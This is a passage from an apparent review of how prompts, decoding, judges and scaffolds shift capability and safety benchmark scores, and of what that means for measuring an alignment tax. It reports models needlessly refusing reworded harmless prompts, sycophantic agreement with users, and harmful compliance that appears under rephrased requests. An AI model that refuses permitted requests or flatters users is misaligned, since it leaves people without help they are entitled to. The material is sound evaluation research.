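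Vishnubhotla and colleagues report a case in which incoherence distorts a trade-off. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school science questions, using both an ordinary method (LoRA) and a variant designed to preserve safety (SafeLoRA). The LoRA version reached 86.9% accuracy, and Llama Guard labeled 48.7% of its responses to the safety prompts harmful. The safest SafeLoRA version had 84.8% accuracy and 4.5% harmful responses. These scores make the trade-off look very favorable, since the harmful response rate fell by 44 percentage points and accuracy by only two.

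However, the ordinary training had left Qwen models answering safety prompts with single letters, and SafeLoRA reduced this problem. Some unknown part of the 44 points therefore comes from more coherent answers. SORRY-Bench's judge has instructions to count any response that doesn't directly help with the request as non-compliant. Under that rule, the single letters would make the ordinary version look very safe, and SafeLoRA might appear to reduce accuracy without improving safety.

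Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by the model's accuracy on a real task, and reporting a measure of coherence beside every safety score. They use perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts the text less well. Evaluators can also calculate the score of a useless strategy. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of agents' behavior are unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" scores 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

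The same audit shows that trade-offs inferred from a few models can be unreliable. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognizing harmless records on R-Judge and avoiding harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, when they used seven models, but only 0.02 when they used 18.

### Tighter definitions and their limits

Metrologists can reply that much of this disagreement comes from loose definitions of what is being measured. "The safety of the model" is too vague, but two laboratories can both measure "the share of responses to JailbreakBench's prompts that contain specific harmful details, according to a named judge". *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a similar step in the language of social science: before building a test, evaluators would write a structured specification of the concept and the patterns that count as instances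 of it. The two traditions are compatible, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes weak construct validity among the problems it names in calling for better metrology.

Some evidence suggests that benchmarks agree more closely when they define what they measure in similar ways. AgentHarm and a set of StrongREJECT prompts with jailbreaks both test whether a model complies with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between them after adjusting for the models' knowledge, although with 19 models the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

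An evaluator who wants to keep the broader claim can include the spread between definitions in the uncertainty budget as definitional uncertainty. For the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the five scorers' unsafe rates range from 12% to 97%. Treating these as the limits of a Type B estimate gives a standard uncertainty of about 25 points, and an interval of ±49 points at $k=2$. Leaving out the most extreme scorer reduces the standard uncertainty to about 10 points, which is still too large to separate most models. Reporting such an interval is honest, but a developer choosing between two training methods would learn little from it.

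The calculation also assumes that every scorer measures the same quantity, with some error. This is plausible for fraud, where the benchmarks rank models similarly, but much less so for privacy, where the correlation was 0.29. If the scorers measure different quantities, an interval around their average would not describe any single property of the model.

A concept can be coherent even when its components correlate weakly. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. A safety score could legitimately combine refusals, privacy and bias in the same way, but someone would have to choose the weights. That choice depends on which harms matter most, and people can disagree about it even when they agree on every measurement. Metrology can make the consequences of each choice explicit, but it has no method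 for deciding whether a model that explains how data breaches happen has done something unsafe.

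## How far prompts, examples and decoding move capability scores

Capability tests with an answer key avoid most disputes about what counts as harm, but their scores still depend on the wording of the prompt, the solved examples in it, and the rules for turning the model's probabilities into text. These effects matter for measuring an alignment tax if they are as large as the tax, which can be only a point or two, as on MMLU in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Some of the best-known figures come from models that are several years old, and newer models behave differently in some respects.

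### Prompt format in older and newer models

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that generates prompt formats with the same meaning. For instance, it can change "Passage:" to "PASSAGE:" or label the options with Roman numerals instead of letters. They tested such formats on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured each task's spread, the gap between the scores of the best and worst formats.

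With ten random formats per task, the median spread between the highest- and lowest-scoring formats was 7.5 points for the LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, a search through 320 formats found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The spread overstates the error from picking one format at random because it compares the two extremes. Treating the 6.4-point spread as the distance between the limits of a Type B estimate gives a standard uncertainty of 1.8 points.

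Changing the prompt format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in another format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so error bars for question sampling would not have shown that the ranking depended on format.

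*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on newer models, including two leading models of 2025. It used six multiple-choice benchmarks, asked the models for the letter of the answer, and altered the prompts without changing the correct answer. The table shows the largest drop in accuracy within each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

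| Model | Typos, spacing and other word changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas or phrases | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The first column matters least for published scores, since evaluators rarely put typos in their prompts on purpose. It is more useful for judging how a model will cope with careless users. The other columns are closer to choices that two laboratories might make differently, and there Claude Opus 4.5's average loss never exceeded two points. Each figure is also the worst of several single runs, so some of it is due to chance. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering reduced the average drop from three kinds of word change only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

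Romanou and colleagues also report that altered prompts account for over a quarter of the variance in the commercial models' results and about half in most of the open ones. These percentages measure something different from Messing's 2.7% for MMLU. Romanou and colleagues count every question whose mark changes, even if as many marks improve as get worse. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, however it was worded, all its variance by this measure would come from prompts and reruns, yet it would score about 50% every time. Messing's percentage is more relevant to an alignment tax, which is a difference between averages.

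### How much comes from extracting the answer

Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates and scored the results in two ways. When scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, Gemma-2-9B got between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge compared the model's written answer with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and it was between 0.5 and 2.0 points for all seven models. Using the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

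On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so a judge is not essential.

Individual answers still changed between templates, but the scores stayed stable because gains and losses offset each other. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. Only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions got the same mark every time, compared with 73% across all six benchmarks. An evaluator who switches templates between the tests before and after safety training will therefore see extra answers change, which widens the paired interval even when the average tax stays the same.

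Better extraction probably explains much of the difference between the 2023 results and later ones, but some sensitivity remains unexplained. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points on paraphrases in the *Brittlebench* tests, more than many reported alignment taxes.

### System prompts for agents

The largest recent effects of wording come from agents. Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)*, tested agents that answer questions about environmental maps by calling 16 tools. A fixed program does the scoring, so no judge adds noise. On the 93 main tasks, replacing the default system prompt (the standing instruction) with a later version had these effects:

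| Model | Default prompt | Later prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.8% | 48.4% | +22.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.1% | 41.9% | +11.8 points |

Gemini led by 4.3 points with the first prompt and trailed by 6.5 with the second. These are single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a change of 22.6 points, because the nine models tested repeatedly had a standard deviation of at most 4.3 points between runs. All-or-nothing scoring probably enlarges the effect. The four best models passed 86–90% of the individual checks, but the leader completed only 61% of the tasks, so a prompt that fixes one common omission can turn many near misses into passes.

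Effects can differ in direction as well as size. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) report a configuration change that improved recognition of users' intentions by 4.6 points on one deployment, worsened it by 3.4 on another, and made no difference on a third. The average change is 0.4 points, but no single correction would suit all three deployments.

### Whether few-shot examples still help

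The number, choice and order of few-shot examples all affect a score. Each extra example clarifies the task and the expected answer format, but also gives the model more of someone else's style to imitate. Poorly chosen examples can mislead the model, for instance if the answer to every one is B. Order can matter because the last example is closest to the question, and even four examples can be ordered in 24 ways. Sclar and colleagues kept both choice and order fixed so that neither would be confused with the effect of format.

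For recent models, the examples may do more harm than good. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K, with examples drawn at random from the training problems. They averaged over ten draws, so the results show how scores change with the number of examples but not with which examples are chosen. After each solution, they asked the model to restate its final answer as a number.

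| Model | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model | 83.8% | 72.2% | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 86.9% | 87.6% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 78.0% | 80.2% | 79.3% |

Examples helped only Llama, which scored slightly higher still (81.4%) with no examples and the words "Let's think step by step". Llama apparently benefited more from being prompted to work through the problem than from seeing a demonstration. For the other two models, the problem seems to have been the style of the examples. When Pushkin and colleagues used solutions the model had written itself, Mathstral recovered to 82–84% and Qwen scored about 89.5%.

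The same experiment shows how differences in answer extraction can look like differences in ability. GSM8K's solutions end with four hash marks and a number, and a common scoring rule looks for that pattern. Under this rule, Qwen scored 3.0% with one example and 81.1% with 16. But with one example it scored 86.9% when it restated its answer, so it could already solve most of the problems, and the additional examples mostly taught it to write the hash marks.

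*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) similarly concludes that worked examples now mainly align the answer's format with what the evaluator expects. It also describes a flaw in open evaluation software that made GSM8K scores without examples look too low. A safety-trained model that keeps to its own conversational style could lose many points under the hash-mark rule even if its mathematical ability is unchanged. This evidence comes mostly from small models that predate today's long-reasoning systems, so evaluators of newer models still need to check both conditions.

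### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

Even at temperature zero, identical runs often produce different text because of the same rounding errors that made batching matter in Thellmann and colleagues' tests. The rounded sum depends on the order of the additions. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. But adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1.

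The order of additions depends on the type and number of processors and on how many requests they handle together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines a near-tie between two tokens. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9%. In another, both were at about 46.6%, with "have" ahead by 0.01 percentage points. From that word on, the two answers can follow different lines of reasoning.

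Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied the most. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, and 1.0 point on MATH500, which has 500. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, had standard deviations of 1.7 and 0.8 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, all four standard deviations fell to between zero and 0.12 points.

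Full 32-bit precision doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit.

Customers of a commercial service have no such option, because the provider decides how to group requests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this grouping as a main reason identical requests get different answers. It also cites Atil and colleagues, who saw accuracy at temperature zero change by double-digit percentages between runs.

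### Seeds and small tests

Reasoning models usually run at higher temperatures, where the random seed also changes the answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on the smaller tests. The 15 is more likely a range, the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered questions cannot exceed 9.1 points. In their main results, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points, and the largest is 8.9.

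They then rechecked published before-and-after comparisons. The OpenRS developers had reported that extra training raised accuracy by 10–15 points on some mathematics tests. Over ten seeds on AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% for the three trained versions and 28.7% for the original model. None of the gains was statistically significant. A reported alignment tax of ten points on such a test could also disappear when the test is repeated over several seeds.

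Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. If the standard deviation is 5 points per run, ten runs of each model give a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference between their mean scores, still too large to detect a two-point tax. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

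Combining tests further reduces the variation that remains after averaging repeated answers. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives results for Qwen3-1.7B with three seeds, each averaged over eight answers per question. On the HMMT 2025 contest, the scores were 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1%. The averages over four contests varied much less, at 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%.

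In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed a model's average score by up to 15 points, and varying top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens, changed it by up to 8. Averaging over seeds does not remove these effects. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best settings for each model, while *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) prefers the same settings for all models. When measuring an alignment tax, this choice is like choosing between the best prompt for each version of the model and one shared prompt.

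### What repeated runs can tell

Blackwell and colleagues suggest reporting a prediction interval, the range in which another laboratory's average is likely to fall if it repeats the same test. After $n$ runs with average $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the interval for the average of another $n$ runs is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\, s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $t$ comes from a standard statistical table and is larger for small $n$. If five runs average 60% with a standard deviation of 1 point, $t$ is 2.78 and the interval is 60 ± 1.8. The usual confidence interval for the long-run average would be ±1.2, because it does not include the random variation in the other laboratory's runs.

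Blackwell and colleagues rarely needed more than three runs to get an interval at most one point wide when they set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed. Their questions were about compass directions and needed only a word or two in reply, so this is a best case. Even then, GPT-3.5 averaged 83.3% through Microsoft's service and 84.0% through OpenAI's, a small but statistically significant difference over 90 runs of each.

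Agent scores, by contrast, can vary widely between runs of the same model. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran one model 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench without changing the setup. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the model had independently had a 69.4% chance of success on every task, the standard deviation would have been 4.7 points. Two runs of this model would differ by more than 5 points about half the time.

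The agent is only partly responsible for the variation in scores between runs. In every run, a model also writes new grading criteria for each task and then judges the agent's work against them. Vaghasiya and colleagues note that separating the two sources of variation would require grading the same recorded work repeatedly.

Repetition has a limit that depends on what the score is meant to represent. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, split the variance of a score on $N$ problems with $R$ runs each into two parts:

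$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variation in difficulty between problems and $\mu_w$ is the average random variation on one problem. More runs per problem reduce only the uncertainty from $\mu_w$. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each. On average, a model's five attempts all passed or all failed on 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs would therefore narrow the interval for similar new problems by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model.

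For the fixed set of 99 problems, only the second part matters, and repetition can reduce it as far as the budget allows. Repetition also helps more with an alignment tax than with a single score, because pairing already removes much of the variation in difficulty. These estimates are for a temperature of 0.3, and $\mu_w$ would probably be larger at the higher temperatures common for reasoning models.

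### Reasoning effort, limits and tools

Current models have settings that older benchmark reports didn't need to mention, such as reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and caution that its results are a lower bound. Reasoning effort can also change safety results, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in the tests with physical devices.

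A token limit can cut off a model's reasoning before it reaches an answer, so the response is marked wrong. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Qwen3-1.7B averaged about 18,600 tokens per answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues reviewed models whose developers had set limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and confirmed in their own tests that tight limits lower accuracy. If safety training makes a model reason longer, a tight limit will produce an alignment tax that a looser limit would remove. The extra tokens would still be a tax, but of the kind Leike measures in compute.

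Agents also face limits on turns and spending. On six comparison tasks in GeoNatureAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 failed all 18 runs under strict rules that counted exceeding a limit as failure. When Diaz-Ireland and colleagues excused runs that had only exceeded a limit, its pass rate was 83%.

Access to tools such as a calculator or web search can also change what a question tests, and a scorer can penalize unexpected methods. In GeoNatureAgent, 68% of failures came from not calling an expected tool, which counts as a failure even if the final answer is right. A report on an alignment tax should therefore state the effort level, the token limit and how many responses reached it, the limits on turns and spending, and the tools available to each version.

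### Effect sizes compared

The table gives shifts in percentage points. Some are standard deviations, marked SD. The last column covers repeated runs with the setting unchanged. Averaging over several prompts can reduce the prompt effects, but only for a claim that covers all those prompts.

| Setting | Typical shift | Extreme shift | Models | Do repeated runs reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt format, best minus worst | 6–8 | 76 | LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 | No |
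| Prompt template on ARC-Challenge, with a judge | SD 0.5–1 | SD 2.0 | Seven models from 2024–25 | No |
| Paraphrased questions, worst version | About 0.5 | 5.7 | Eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | No |
| Agent's system prompt | 12 | 23 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | No |
| Adding few-shot examples on GSM8K | 1–13, up or down | 86, with strict answer extraction | 7–8B models from 2024 | No |
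| Hardware and batch size at temperature zero | SD about 1 on 500 questions | SD 9 on 30 questions | 7–8B models from 2024–25 | Only if the hardware or batch size varies; 32-bit arithmetic nearly removes it |
| Random seed on 30 questions | SD 3–7 | SD 9 | Small models from 2024–25 | Yes |
| Temperature between 0 and 1 | Varies by model | 15 | Small reasoning models from 2025 | No |
| Full rerun of LiveMCPBench | SD 5.4 | 19 between best and worst of 23 runs | MiniMax M2.7 | Yes |
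| Limits on turns and spending | Varies by task | 83 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No |
| Reasoning effort | Varies by task | 22, in unsafe outcomes | GPT-6 Astra | No |

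## How far judges, wording and answer format move safety scores

Like capability scores, safety scores depend on prompts and decoding. Most also depend on a judge, which has its own prompt, and small changes to that prompt can change a safety score by more than the improvement reported for most safety methods.

### Twelve instructions for one judge

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labeled every response under each of 12 instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behavior. They differed in whether the judge was told to assess each claim in a response or give a single overall verdict, and in whether it was given the role of an experienced safety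 expert. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations. Because the responses stayed the same, every change in a model's score came from the judge.

| Tested model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest change from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
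| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

DeepSeek V3's 12 rates have a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The sampling error for 400 requests is about 2.2 points, so an error bar based only on sampling error would leave out most of the uncertainty.

Rewording the judge's instruction changed the harmful rate more than switching between claim-level and overall verdicts, or adding an expert role. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 21.1% with the instruction "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% with "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level." Zhang has no explanation for why one phrasing makes the judge stricter.

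Copyright requests produced most of the variation. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the instructions, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. Because copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, it alone could shift the overall rate by 9.9 points, compared with the 11.9-point shift in the average over the six models. The definition of harm probably contributed, because a song lyric is not obviously "actionable information" and a judge has to guess whether a close paraphrase counts. Scores on a benchmark without copyright requests would probably vary much less than the headline figure suggests.

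The rankings were fairly stable. Switching from one instruction to another changed the order of about one in 18 pairs of models on average. DeepSeek V3 always ranked as the least safe, but models in the middle changed places. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one claim-by-claim instruction (7.9% against 5.8%) but a lower one under an overall-verdict instruction (15.0% against 16.8%).

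Zhang left out about 4.6% of the judge's outputs because they were unreadable. The paper reports a check that this made no difference, but the check gives a range of 6.4 points for GLM-5 and the main results give 18.6, so the check seems to describe a different set of judgments. The lack of human labels is a larger problem. The experiment shows that the 12 instructions produce different harmful rates, but DeepSeek V3's true rate could be near 13%, near 37% or outside that range.

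The 12 instructions may also have differed slightly in meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this more strictly. Their judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether the agents had broken a written safety policy. Three people checked each rewrite of the policy and accepted it only if they all agreed that it kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and threshold. Weng and colleagues also reran the original policy to see how many verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted that share.

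Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed 3.5–7.6% of verdicts beyond chance for three of the four small judges. For the fourth, GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 1.1%, which was not significant. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect, at 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A deliberately more lenient policy changed 32–71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the judges were responding to what the policy required. Safety scores may have moved less than these percentages, because verdict changes in opposite directions cancel out in a score.

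With a larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, rewording the policy changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same policy did. Weng and colleagues still rate this judge "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases, which seems harsh given the rerun result. Sensitivity to wording may be shrinking as judges improve, but one large judge is weak evidence for that.

### Why wording mattered less in Messing's data

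In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, which seems to contradict Zhang's result. The main difference is that Messing used three judges and Zhang used one. The wording affected each of Messing's judges differently, so most of the effect averaged out, while Zhang's score included the full effect on a single judge. Weng and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their judges rarely changed their verdicts on the same cases. For any two judges, both changed their verdicts in fewer than a fifth of the cases where at least one did.

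The responses differed too. Messing's judges considered 94% of the responses safe, which leaves few cases for wording to affect. In Zhang's data, GPT-4.1's harmful rate was also low, at 3–5%, and varied by only 2.1 points. Someone testing only GPT-4.1 would have concluded that the instructions hardly matter.

Zhang also tried three judge models, but gave them different instructions. GLM-5 looked like the strictest judge, with an average harmful rate of 14.2% compared with about 8% for the other two. But GLM-5 was given all the wordings that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 stricter, so part of its apparent strictness may come from the wording.

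### One request in five forms

Most benchmarks also word each harmful request in only one way. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 requests from HarmBench and a similar collection, each in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a translation, a mixture of two languages and a less direct phrasing. Every model received identical text at temperature zero. The judge, which came from a company with no models in the test, labeled a response unsafe if it gave practically useful help with the harmful request.

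No form had the highest unsafe rate for every model, and the average across models stayed between 8% and 13% for all five forms. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, six were significant after correction, and most of those showed a lower unsafe rate. For example, the less direct phrasing lowered DeepSeek-V3's unsafe rate from 18.9% to 6.8%. Some of that drop is misleading, because the judge found that only 82% of the less direct versions kept the original intent.

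The results change if a request counts as unsafe whenever at least one of its five forms gets an unsafe response. The table's average over the five forms is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Original wording | Average of five forms | Worst single form | Unsafe in at least one form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
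| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

The share of requests with at least one unsafe form, shown in the last column, exceeds the unsafe rate for the worst single form by 3.3 to 12.9 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the original wording gives too optimistic an estimate. It does underestimate the share in the last column, but for three of the five models it gives a higher unsafe rate than the average of the forms. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 14.9% on the original wording is above its average across forms but far below its share of requests with at least one unsafe form.

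These are different measurands. An average can go up or down when an evaluator adds a form, but the share unsafe in at least one form (the union) can only stay the same or grow. If the forms failed independently with rates $p_1,\dots,p_k$, it would be

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-p_j)$$

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this gives 42%. If the forms all failed on the same requests, the union would equal the rate for the worst single form, 14.9%. The observed union, 27.8%, lies between the two. Some gap above the worst form was therefore almost inevitable, and only its size is informative. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) raises the same problem for jailbreak tests, where papers compare success rates that combine repeated attempts in different ways. A union over five forms is also not comparable with a union over ten, even if the rest of the protocol matches.

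Evaluators have to choose before testing whether to use the union, which suits questions about someone who keeps rephrasing a request until it works, or the average, which suits questions about typical requests. Three of the five forms found an average of 85% of the unsafe requests that all five found together, but this figure applies only to these forms, and nobody has defined the full set of possible rewordings.

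Responses to harmless requests were similarly unstable. Zhou and colleagues gave the models 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. For between 6% and 18% of these prompts, the models answered the original wording but refused at least one other form.

### Why label noise is zero in one study and large in others

To check whether chance had produced the extra unsafe responses, Zhou and colleagues ran the original wording five times on two of the models. None of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe for either model, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of such changes at 1.0% for each. The labels held even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in wording.

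Other researchers have found substantial noise at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges compare the same pairs of answers ten times with the model version fixed. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Weng and colleagues found that 0.7–6.8% of pairs of identical reruns disagreed.

The judge model explains part of this range. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent judge in both studies. But the choice of judge can't explain Zhou and colleagues' zero, because they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two noisier judges in Ayyagari's tests. The task seems to matter more. Ayyagari's judges chose the better of two answers, and where a judge was inconsistent at all, about 40% of its verdicts changed. Zhou and colleagues asked whether a response contained usable harmful content, which is easy to judge consistently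 when the response is a plain refusal, and the two models they retested had refused 77% and 89% of the original requests.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) supports this explanation. One judge labeled identical copies of responses and gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs from a Llama model but 3.61% of pairs from a Qwen model. The judge's default temperature probably added noise, but it was the same for both models. Label noise therefore depends on both the judge and the responses, so a value of zero from one test doesn't carry over to a test with more borderline responses.

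Even the larger rates of change between runs have little effect on an average score. If 5% of 400 labels change in random directions between two runs, the two scores will typically differ by about 1 point. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts, but the leading models were the same in all ten runs. Rewording the instructions affects the average more because it moves many labels in the same direction.

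### Multiple choice, open answers and scaffolds

Many safety benchmarks use multiple-choice questions to avoid relying on judges, but this format also affects the scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them), share resisting | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
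| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge scored the open ones, so the score differences reflect both the answer format and the scorer. They can't establish that a model behaves more safely when it writes freely. Open answers raised all three safety scores and lowered the MMLU score. If a developer tested a model with multiple-choice questions before training and open ones afterward, the model would therefore appear to have gained safety and lost capability, even if the training had no effect.

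The effect of answer format also depended on the model. On sycophancy, switching from answer options to open answers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 32.9 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.9, which turned a 15-point lead for GPT-5.2 into a 15-point lead for Opus. With only 70 sycophancy questions, each lead is roughly two standard errors, so the reversal is likely but not certain.

This experiment followed from a much larger one on scaffolds, the software that organizes a model's calls when it works as an agent. Gringras tested six leading models from February 2026 on BBQ, TruthfulQA and tests of sycophancy and refusals, for a total of 60,112 scored responses. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The first let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The second had another copy of the model criticize the model's initial answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each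 question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results. The first two changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%.

Some of that loss came from the format, because the calls that answered the parts rarely included the answer options. When Gringras put the options back on 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of its loss, DeepSeek V3.2 66% and GPT-5.2 40%, but Llama 4 Maverick recovered nothing. The new instructions may also have helped in other ways, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of the options.

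Opposite effects also cancelled out in the averages. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama's from 11.0% to 29.8%. A correction based on the average would have been wrong by more than 15 points for both models.

An earlier version of Gringras's study scored its refusal test by searching responses for refusal phrases. When a judge rescored the responses, one result for DeepSeek changed from a fall of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6. The phrase search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

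Gringras then asked whether an average over the four benchmarks and four ways of running the model would rank models reliably. Generalizability theory answers this with a coefficient:

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{benchmark}}}{4}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{scaffold}}}{4}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{16}}$$

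The numerator is the variance of lasting differences between models. The other terms measure differences that depend on which benchmarks and scaffolds the evaluator chose. A value of 1 means the models' relative positions would not change with other choices, and 0 means the average contains no lasting differences.

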